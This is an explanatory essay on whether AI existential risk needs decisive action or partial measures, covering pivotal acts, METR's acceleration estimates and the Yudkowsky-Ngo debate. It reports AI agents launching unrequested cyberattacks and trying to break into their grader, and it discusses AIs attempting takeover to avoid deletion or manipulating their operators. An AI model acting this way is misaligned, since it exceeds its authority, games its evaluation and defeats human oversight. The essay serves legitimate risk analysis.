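# Whether reducing existential risk from AI takes decisive intervention or can be served by partial measures

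## The risk, and the question of how much intervention it takes

Existential risk from AI is the chance that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who take the risk seriously disagree about how large it is and, separately, about what would reduce it. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 20% can therefore want very different laws. Some people think that only a measure strong enough to stop every dangerous project can help. Others think that delays, limits on computing power, controls on chips and ordinary regulation each reduce the risk somewhat.

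### Misalignment and takeover

The worry centres on superintelligence, or AI much more capable than the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No company has announced such a system, though several say they aim to build one. A superintelligence would be enormously useful if it pursued what its developers or users intended. Getting an AI system to do that is the problem of alignment, and a system that pursues something else is misaligned.

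Misalignment is hard to rule out because developers train modern AI rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. They set up a network with hundreds of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and an automated process changes the weights until the network's outputs score well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can edit the weights by hand to give the system a chosen goal, or be certain how it will act in situations unlike its training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt, and they concede that these are general intuitions rather than a full defence of the claim that alignment is hard.

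Small examples of the problem already exist. In an experiment described in BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, the researcher Owain Evans and his team gave a language model some narrow extra training, and it began to praise dictators and give malicious advice. A more serious case came in 2026 with agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. A swarm of them at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. They also tried to break into the program that graded their work. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called this the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, after the two companies involved. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities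 could have done catastrophic damage. The incident is good evidence of the misalignment, but the greater abilities are a forecast.

The feared outcome is an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, defined the term in a November 2026 lecture that Wells (2026) quotes at length in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and a person trying to stop them would be about as effective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. The systems could cause human extinction deliberately, to prevent humans from building powerful competitors, or accidentally, by pursuing goals in which human survival had no place. Humanity might also survive. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he considers even a takeover that everyone survived to be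 the end of human self-determination, so that outcome is an existential risk too.

Advanced AI brings dangers besides takeover, including engineered pandemics, wars set off by a shifting balance of power, and police states with perfect surveillance. Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive those. Most of the argument over how drastic an intervention has to be is about takeover, because humanity would have no second chance after it.

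### Where frontier models come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Its developers need compute (the computing power to train and run it), data (what it learns from), and algorithms (the methods that turn compute and data into ability). People often measure training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

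Operations on that scale require thousands of specialised chips, and the expense leaves most frontier AI work to a handful of companies in the United States and China. Anthropic alone had $895.4 billion of compute commitments in autumn 2026, against revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

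Chips and algorithms pose different problems for policy. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, while algorithms are ideas that leak and steadily improve. Because of those improvements, a fixed amount of compute trains a more capable model each year. A government that could count every chip in the world would therefore still see only part of AI development.

Recursive self-improvement would change the pace of all this. It means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do the next round better or faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for the end point, a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable, but reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much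 code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. By September, Amodei was using the term more loosely, for a process already starting across the industry. The end point is better called full recursive self-improvement, since much can happen before it.

If AI doubles the speed of AI research, an ability that looked four years away is two years away, and it will arrive even sooner if the better models speed up research again. This is a concern because laws, inspections and human understanding do not speed up at the same rate. Safety research may, if AI can do that too, but this is not guaranteed.

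### The pace in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 trying to find out how much of this was already happening. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute and headcount. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

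The public part of the case rests on an index that combines scores from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have climbed about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

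So the doubling is a best guess, and the low end of the range is close to no acceleration. The tests also have clear right answers, and METR was unsure how far the result applies to messier work. But METR had seen more evidence than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up, so outsiders have to take METR's judgment partly on trust. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights what may be the most far-reaching finding, that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

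Anthropic's safety policy requires it to treat AI-driven research as a heightened risk once it observes or expects two years' worth of progress, at the old pace, in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company reached that decision. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the disclosure, it had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

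Zinner's title refers to a problem with such thresholds, which is that test scores reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. METR ran into the same difficulty with the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The private version of the report implied a speed-up of 1.97, just under the threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it. If people with inside access cannot settle the question four months later, a law that waits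 for proof of acceleration will take effect late.

Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, monitor its staff and AI systems for signs of trouble, and test alignment more systematically. Its policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

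### How far estimates of the danger differ

Christiano opened his November lecture in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, pressed him on the nearer term. Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, put the risk of takeover over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. These are one expert's judgments and don't come from a model or dataset. Two of them assume that development doesn't slow down. Christiano hopes governments will slow it sharply, and he thinks this would lower the odds of takeover, but he expects the risk to stay "exceptionally high" even then.

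Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, but depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Scher and colleagues cite his earlier estimate of a 10 to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. This is compatible with his claim, since the estimate is a forecast and the claim is about what good choices could achieve. Amodei wants to slow AI development down, and regards stopping or pausing it as infeasible and undesirable. He runs a company with a great deal of money riding on AI development going ahead, so his arguments should be examined closely, though not dismissed for that reason.

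Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a position between these two. He told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt this whole framing. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform society over decades because people and organisations take that long to adapt. They argue that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence are a mistake, and that governments should work on making society resilient to ordinary failures and misuse. This view appeals even to some people who follow the field closely. Turner (2026) admits in *Anthropic is not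 pitching Normal Technology* that he believes it on some days, until he reads something like Anthropic's prospectus.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept METR's figures, which show fast progress on tests, and still expect slow change elsewhere. Christiano poses a stronger challenge to their view. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still end up beyond human control. If he is right, the slow spread of AI through offices and hospitals offers less protection than it seems to, because the danger arises before that spread begins.

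Survey estimates also vary widely. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, assuming someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. That figure cannot be averaged with Christiano's or Amodei's because they concern different events and time spans and rest on different assumptions.

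Scher and colleagues argue that the exact probability of extinction hardly matters. Even a 10% chance is unacceptable, they write, given that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. This is a strong argument that societies should be willing to give up a lot to reduce the risk, but it doesn't establish which measures would reduce it. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a dozen modest rules would do more good than a treaty that no country signs.

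### A six-week delay and a worldwide ban

Two proposals of very different size are both called slowing AI. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, one that might last decades.

If safety increases in proportion to the length of a pause, six weeks provides a little more than one percent of the benefit of a ten-year halt, less whatever is lost because only one company is waiting. That contribution is small but real, and other companies and governments could add to it.

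Now suppose instead that catastrophe happens if anyone builds superintelligence before alignment is solved, and that the solution is many years off. The six-week delay then changes when one company reaches the danger, and perhaps not even when the world does. A hundred such delays, each at a different company while the rest carry on, would not change the outcome. The delay provides a small share of the ban's benefit under the first supposition but none under this one.

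## What makes an intervention decisive or partial

Most proposals fall between clearly partial measures, such as Anthropic's six-week delay, and clearly decisive ones, such as a worldwide ban that held for as long as needed. People arguing about these proposals often mean different things by the same words. The most influential attempt at a definition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. In 2015 he wrote up the term "pivotal act" for Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment.

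### The Arbital definition

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later." The billion-year horizon excludes events that matter a great deal now but have little effect on the distant future. If a malfunction made thousands of robotic cars run over pedestrians, many people would die, but humanity would recover. An AI takeover would also change the distant future.

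"Pivotal" originally covered anything that settled humanity's fate, including its destruction. This caused confusion because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, so the answer to "how hard are pivotal acts?" depended on which kind was meant. In November 2021 a colleague edited the page, with Yudkowsky's agreement, to match how researchers had started using the term. A pivotal act is now a good event that upsets "the current gameboard", either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one.

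The gameboard test is stricter than the billion-year test. A safety rule that raised humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would save, in expectation, 80 million of the eight billion people now alive, before counting any descendants. Its expected benefit a billion years from now would be enormous, but Yudkowsky would not call it pivotal.

He explains why by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards, in which a few aces stand for superintelligences and the many other cards stand for lesser AI systems. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. The dealer keeps going until an ace or some other card that ends the game turns up. Companies may produce any number of chess programs and voice assistants first, but the research continues and the aces remain in the deck.

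A joker that kept every ace out of play for good would end the danger, though Yudkowsky notes that this would not necessarily be a good result. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, even though the game would continue. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be pivotal. He calls a card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% "highly desirable, but not pivotal". Many such cards might together have a large effect, but none would be pivotal on its own.

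Yudkowsky also gives the example of a limited AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the simulated brains, known as uploads, at 10,000 times normal speed. He counts this as pivotal. The uploads might still fail to solve alignment, but they could do centuries of research in a few weeks, without having to race the rest of the world at equal speed. He considers a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies borderline, but doesn't say why. Perhaps it is because such a government could prevent catastrophe for a century and then lose control. He does not count curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis as pivotal.

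The concept of a pivotal act was meant partly to help work out which limited AI would be worth building. It is easy to make something perfectly safe that cannot perform a pivotal act, such as Yudkowsky's example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He has since argued that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform one.

Yudkowsky asks people not to stretch the term, and he expects them to be tempted to. Suppose a funder who fears extinction offers grants for AI safety. A researcher who would rather write about unemployed truck drivers can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile, and hostile countries are more likely to race each other to build AI. Even if every step is true, the paper would have only a small effect on relations between nations, which depend on thousands of other things, and the funder would have paid for work that universities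 would have done anyway.

The LessWrong writer Raemon (2022) complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using "pivotal act" loosely, for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. One reader objected to the Arbital page on the term, which treats misusing it as a discourtesy. The reader suspected that the page's usage came from about half a dozen people talking at MIRI's office, and argued that such a small group can't make it rude for everyone else to use two ordinary words differently.

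### The Riemann hypothesis as a test case

One of Yudkowsky's examples has now happened. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the proof, one using an independently written checker, finished without errors.

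Yudkowsky has been right so far that this would not be pivotal, since the theorem neither solved alignment nor stopped anyone from building AI. Arbital also discusses a similar case, an AI confined so tightly that it can only output checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Such an AI could advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Yudkowsky added that MIRI would change its mind if someone found one.

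The news alarmed him anyway. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he compared it to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is well short of weapons grade but might soon reach it by the same process. He expects the methods to make AI very good at anything testable, including improving AI. His alarm is consistent with his old verdict, because an event can be an important warning of danger without adding to the danger.

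The warning may also be false. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, says the ability to prove such a theorem may not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, accepts that AI research will speed up but is still encouraged, because Claude kept at a very hard problem without giving up or breaking into anyone's computers. Snider thinks AI might therefore be able to automate alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust. A commenter answered that this helps only if there is a robust method of alignment to find. Even if Snider is right, the pivotal event would be the alignment research, and the proof is just evidence that such research is possible.

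The proof could also have political effects. According to The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Silicon Valley leaders responded to the proof by urging limits on AI. If a treaty eventually followed, the proof would be one of its many causes, and Yudkowsky's rule against stretching the term is meant to exclude such indirect credit.

### Size, permanence, force and acting alone

People arguing about pivotal acts often conflate a large effect, a permanent effect, the use of force, and action by a single party. Any of these can occur without the others.

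The size of an intervention's effect is separate from its permanence. Bombing every chip factory on Earth would have a huge effect, but within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or found algorithms good enough to build dangerous AI on the old chips. A safety rule that permanently raised the odds of a good outcome by one percentage point would have a small effect. Yudkowsky's definition requires a lasting difference to the outcome, which a temporary act can sometimes produce. One of his candidates is an AI that prevents anyone from creating a hostile superintelligence, "in the nice case, only temporarily".

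The idea that a pivotal act must involve force or a single actor comes from a narrower use of the term. Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, criticises the idea that a team with a safe AI should "forcibly (even if nonviolently)" shut down every rival project. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he describes a pivotal act as a single world-changing act and contrasts it with a change that many institutions bring about together. Arbital's definition contains neither restriction, so uploading fifty volunteers could qualify even though it coerces nobody. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, says people confuse the term with using AI to take over the world, and offers an example "without a Monolithic Control Structure". Force also isn't enough to make an act decisive. If police shut down a data centre for breaking a local law,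 existential risk would hardly change.

Taking over the world is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Unlike a pivotal act, which is an action, it is a position that someone holds. The United States may have come close to such a position when it alone had nuclear weapons, though this is debatable, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and army. The United States did not try to conquer the world. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains, the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination can also be much harder than destruction, because the winner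 may need to be safe from every future attack.

A pivotal act does not require this advantage, since countries could agree to a lasting ban without any of them dominating the rest. The advantage also does not make the world safe, because a company whose AI could overpower everyone would still need to align that AI. A commenter on *The Three Filters* similarly argued that a company would have to take over while still controlling a system it had not yet aligned. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without the advantage, for example by launching an attack that destroyed both humanity and itself.

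A decisive intervention is an action or agreement that by itself settles whether catastrophe is avoided, or drastically improves the odds. A partial measure lowers or delays the risk without changing the odds that much, and it leaves some dangerous projects running or free to restart. It may be permanent, like a liability law, or temporary, like Anthropic's delay. It may be compulsory or voluntary, and one company or a hundred countries may adopt it. The two kinds differ only in how much they affect the outcome, which depends on the state of the world as well as on the measure.

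### Three hard cases

Suppose every country signs a treaty against building superintelligence and keeps it for ten years. If alignment takes eight years to solve, and developers then use the solution, the treaty is decisive. If alignment takes thirty years, the treaty is a partial measure, because the world faces the same danger a decade later, though perhaps better prepared. The treaty's effect also depends on how far away superintelligence was when the countries signed. If it was one year away, researchers get about eleven years to prepare instead of one. If it was thirty years away, the treaty expires before anyone could have built it.

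A reply to Raemon's post argued that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with some way of turning the extra years into lasting safety. It also raised a concern about fixed-length delays, because they rely on researchers achieving something very new by a set date. Acts that provide as much time as proves necessary are safer, but they require much more from a treaty.

A moratorium that leaks delays superintelligence for an unknown length of time. If a covert project builds superintelligence in the fourth year, the delay was at most four years. A smuggled batch of chips too small to train anything dangerous does far less harm. Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to LessWrong, expects that a moratorium enforced with today's tools would probably fail before alignment research caught up. He hopes that limited AI systems could improve enforcement, through better cybersecurity and control of compute,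 while researchers learned how to align stronger systems. He also argues that a pivotal act need not be unilateral, and that a conventional moratorium that works is one. The person he was debating reserved the term for enforcement so powerful that it would blindside most of the world's governments. Nesov is right under Arbital's definition, which classifies an act by its result.

The effect of a national ban on AI development depends on the country. A ban in Portugal would change almost nothing. A ban in the United States would stop many of the leading companies, but Chinese developers could continue, so it would be a partial measure unless China stopped too. If every capable developer were in the United States, the same law would stop them all until someone started again elsewhere.

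Defenders of a national ban may reply that it would persuade other countries to follow. Arbital's rule excludes weak contributions to something that has many other causes, but it doesn't exclude every indirect effect, since the uploads also help only by doing research that might fail. A ban could therefore count as pivotal if it were the only thing still needed for a treaty, but its defenders would have to show that it was, not just that it would set a good example.

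### Whether the term is useful

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit thinks people would reason better about the risk if they stopped using the term. In a reply to Raemon, he objected that it artificially divides a continuous range of actions. Yudkowsky's own examples support this objection, since a one-point improvement falls on one side of the line and a change from 10% to 90% on the other, with no natural place to draw the line between them. Yudkowsky concedes that people wouldn't need the category if they could put solid numbers on each intervention, but he doubts that they can.

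Kulveit also thinks the term pushes people towards heroic plans. He grants that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting the plant down safely, but he says complex systems mostly become safe through other kinds of intervention. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant, for example, by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure doesn't spread. *AI Safety Endgame Stories* adds the political worry that most stories in which one actor clearly saves the world involve that actor seeking power, so most actors would do better to aim for delay.

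Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that advanced AI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process leads from here to a good future without major deliberate events. He argued that general lessons about complex systems don't help if this situation is the exception to them. Kulveit thought a smooth path was quite possible. As systems become more powerful, developers may find that aligned ones perform better, which would give them their own reasons to work on alignment, though he did not claim that this would be enough.

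Bensinger's reply assumes that only a large deliberate event can prevent catastrophe, which is much of what is in dispute. If that is true, people should look for such an event. Kulveit's comparison to a power plant is also imperfect, because engineers have learned a good deal from nuclear accidents that humanity survived, while an AI takeover might leave no one able to learn from it.

Raemon, who was unsure how to think about pivotal acts, suggested that people who dislike the idea should drop the term instead of watering it down. He wanted to keep the requirement that any plan should eventually get the world out of the period of acute danger. He thought many vague plans don't do this, even in combination. Kulveit agreed that it is worth asking where a plan is supposed to end safely, but did not accept that many small changes generally fail to add up.

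## The argument that no weak measure can be enough

Much of the case that only a decisive intervention will do goes back to Yudkowsky. In September 2021 he argued about it over several days with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose full-time job was working out plans for governing AI. Ngo and Yudkowsky typed their debate into chat channels that MIRI had set up, and MIRI published the transcripts. Yudkowsky restated his side at greater length, and more bluntly, in 2022. His argument comes down to five premises:

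1. Soon after one group can build AI capable of destroying the world, several others can too.
2. Unless someone stops all of them, one will build it unsafely and cause a catastrophe.
3. Stopping all of them takes great power over the world.
4. People cannot do it now without AI.
5. No AI able to do it is safe merely because it is weak.

If the first three premises are true, no weak measure is enough, because a rule that slows some developers or binds most of them still leaves someone free to cause the catastrophe. The last two explain why Yudkowsky thought the solution had to involve a powerful AI. If people can't stop everyone unaided, and no harmless AI can do it for them, then somebody has to build a dangerous AI, align it well enough to do this one job, and use it before others catch up. Yudkowsky expressed the point about harmless AI by saying that there are no pivotal weak acts, meaning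 pivotal acts that an AI could perform while too weak to be dangerous.

Yudkowsky never numbered the premises like this. He also asked readers of the transcripts not to report any one point as his main idea, because he was often just answering whatever Ngo had raised.

### "Burn all GPUs"

The best-known phrase from these discussions, which relates to premise 3, is Yudkowsky's "melt all GPUs" (2021) or "burn all GPUs" (2022). He used it as an example of an act powerful enough to stop every dangerous project. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that train most AI models.

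He meant it to show the scale of action required. He told Ngo that he did not plan to do it and that it would be a poor choice, because a system that hunted down every chip would have to operate in the open world, where countless details make an AI harder to align. He had another act in mind, which he did not name. An AI would be easier to align for that act, but it was just as far outside what politicians would consider.

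The marker gave Yudkowsky a quick way to test proposals for making AI safe. He would ask whether a method could align a system strong enough to shut down all the GPUs in the world. If it couldn't, he thought, the method worked only on systems too weak to stop anyone, and some other company would destroy the world a few months later. He gave the example of releasing GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments, which he thought would be nice but would not stop anyone from building anything.

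Yudkowsky called the marker a mild overestimate of the power required. The size of the overestimate matters because "power" can mean the ability to overcome people who resist or the authority to direct people who mostly comply. Destroying chips against their owners' wishes takes an enormous amount of the first kind. Governments already have the second kind, and use it when they close a data centre on their own territory. The United States and China could together close most frontier projects without new technology. Premise 3 is plausible if it means that stopping everyone would take the combined authority of several great powers, but they would not yet need an AI to do it.

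Christiano made a related objection in his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Many of Yudkowsky's examples involve an AI company that gains overwhelming military power and then uses it for something modest, like restricting the supply of powerful computers. The same power would let the company dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see the company as a threat to their existence. Christiano thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly those states would respond. Critch objects to one team acting alone for similar reasons.

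### How soon others catch up

In 2021 Yudkowsky guessed that, in the best case, only a few groups would have dangerously capable AI for the first three months to two years. In 2022 he estimated that five more groups would have it within two years of the first. He did not derive these figures from a model or data. His reasoning is stronger than the figures, since chips are widespread and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given result.

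In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to quantify that reduction. Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis that found a 44-fold improvement in efficiency over seven years. At that rate, a training run that takes 44,000 chips today would take 1,000 in seven years and about 23 in fourteen. Yudkowsky accepted that governments in control of all the training chips could keep advanced AI contained for the first seven years, provided that everyone knew where the danger began and nobody was tempted to approach it. He was less confident about what would happen after a breakthrough as large as the one that began modern deep learning, when governments might have to control individual chips. He would not be surprised if people eventually got human-level AI running on a home computer from 1995, though it might take a hundred years or a thousand.

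Premise 1 is probably the safest of the five, at least if "soon" can mean several years. It also gives some support to weak measures. On Yudkowsky's account, one group has to act while only a few have dangerous AI, so the length of that period matters. A rule that stretched it from three months to two years would give those groups eight times as long. Such a rule would not be enough by itself, but someone who accepted the whole argument should still want it.

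### Whether everyone has to be stopped

Premise 2 assumes that one badly built AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, even in a world with many well-behaved ones. Christiano doubts this. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger without stopping anyone from building AI, and that no single contribution would have to be pivotal. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as badly secured computers that a hostile AI could take over.

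Christiano also considers it unrealistic that an AI would suddenly defeat humanity by inventing some decisive technology, as in Yudkowsky's stories. He expects that slightly weaker AI systems would by then have either transformed human research, giving the defenders much better technology too, or killed people in more boring ways.

Whether defence could work depends partly on how hard it is compared with attack. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* points out that the case for a pre-emptive pivotal act assumes that people can't realistically defend themselves. If defence is easier than attack, building defences makes at least as much sense as striking first. But a defence against one kind of weapon would not be enough, because a superintelligence would choose a different kind, so the defenders have to be ready for methods that nobody has thought of yet.

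Defenders also have to succeed every time. If each attempted takeover independently has a 1% chance of success, humanity has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts. If defenders instead learn enough from each failed attempt to halve the next one's chance of success, the total risk stays below 2% however many attempts there are. So over many attempts, humanity's position could be fairly safe or nearly hopeless, depending on whether defenders can learn from failed attacks.

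*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that expects its developers to delete or replace it may attempt a takeover even with little chance of success, and that an AI may also overestimate its own abilities. Humanity could then face its first takeover attempts from systems no stronger than itself. Yudkowsky responds to hopes of this kind by arguing that the attempt that matters is the first by a system able to win, and that new problems may appear only at that level. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on this first critical try, but he thinks people can learn useful things from experiments and failures before it.

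Fear of retaliation might also deter an AI or its owner from attacking. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that deterrence is unlikely to work, even if every AI does what its owner wants. As the technology spreads, its owners end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by betraying the others although all would do better by cooperating. They play it only once, and the first to attack probably wins by hiding while its AI improves itself exponentially. If this is right, solving alignment would not refute premise 2, because malicious people could take the place of misaligned machines. But this argument assumes that the attacker can stay hidden and improve faster than rivals who may start with far more computing power. No such contest has ever happened, so these assumptions are untested, as are the ones behind Christiano's more hopeful picture. Premise 2 is therefore much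 less certain than premise 1.

### Whether people could do it without AI

Yudkowsky defended premise 4 by arguing that if stopping everyone did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and as far as he could tell no such act existed. The people who want dangerous projects stopped face others who are about as capable and don't want to stop.

Ngo suggested two candidates. One was to monitor all potential AI projects so well that the United States and China could work on AI jointly without either suspecting the other of racing in private. The other was to produce arguments or demonstrations of the danger that would scare the world's main decision-makers into holding back progress. Yudkowsky replied that monitoring would either be politically infeasible, judging by how countries behave "in history books instead of fantasy", or be too weak to prevent disaster once the know-how had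 spread. He equated producing sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align.

The second reply overlooks that the truth can frighten people without anyone manipulating them, as when a demonstration shows that an AI has escaped its controls. The first reply may be right, but it is a prediction about what governments will agree to, so evidence about governments could be a reason to revise it, whatever turns out to be true about AI.

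Ngo later compared the situation with nuclear weapons. He said that a 1930s Yudkowsky would have called an accurate forecast of the next eighty years "insanely optimistic". That Yudkowsky could have predicted that anyone would be able to build a bomb in a back yard thirty years after the first one, and Ngo admitted that he would have had no compelling answer at the time. People could plan arms control properly only once they knew details such as how uranium enrichment works. Ngo thought something similar had already happened with AI, because limits on computing power had seemed a less obvious option when progress appeared to depend mainly on algorithms.

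Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought the world had been lucky. Many countries had no uranium to mine, centrifuges were hard to build, and the few great powers didn't want the technology to spread. Nuclear weapons also don't make their owners rich, whereas he expected more powerful AI to produce more wealth until it reached an unmarked point and killed everyone. He said he would be a lot more cheerful if extra power brought no extra wealth, if AI depended entirely on hardware, and if the danger point were clearly labelled. Ngo conceded that AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is so much more useful, and Yudkowsky conceded that a narrow supply chain might make AI chips easier to control.

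The researcher Carl Shulman added in comments that treaties have had mixed results for identifiable reasons. The treaty against biological weapons failed, he said, because the major powers didn't care much about those weapons and signed it without any means of verification. The treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons did include verification, and it worked. He thought the equivalent failure for AI would be for countries to sign pleasant, unenforced safety principles and all keep building AI. Yudkowsky called this "INCREDIBLY PLAUSIBLE".

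None of this proves premise 4 false. Ngo had no worked-out political plan, and expected to take quite a long time to find governance plans he was excited about. Christiano agreed that not building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, because it requires cooperation that has often failed when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. COVID had made him less confident that humanity rises to such challenges. But he still gave this kind of policy change a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gave survival by any route. If that comparison is right, a treaty is a better bet than an AI company with overwhelming power, even if the treaty will probably fail.

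### Whether a useful AI has to be dangerous

An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do great harm whatever it tries. Yudkowsky thought that no such AI could stop every rival project, because abilities carry over between tasks. Nobody can easily build a system that is very good at driving red cars but can't drive blue ones. Similarly, an AI that can work out how to stop every rival project can work out how to do many other things to people against their will.

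Ngo tried several ways of separating them. He described an AI that only writes plans for humans to carry out, and one that forgets what it is doing if it runs for more than a week or a month. He also asked whether developers could train a system to spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing advanced technology while spending 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He accepted limits on an AI's attention as a sensible precaution, but thought all such precautions together would still not make the problem safe.

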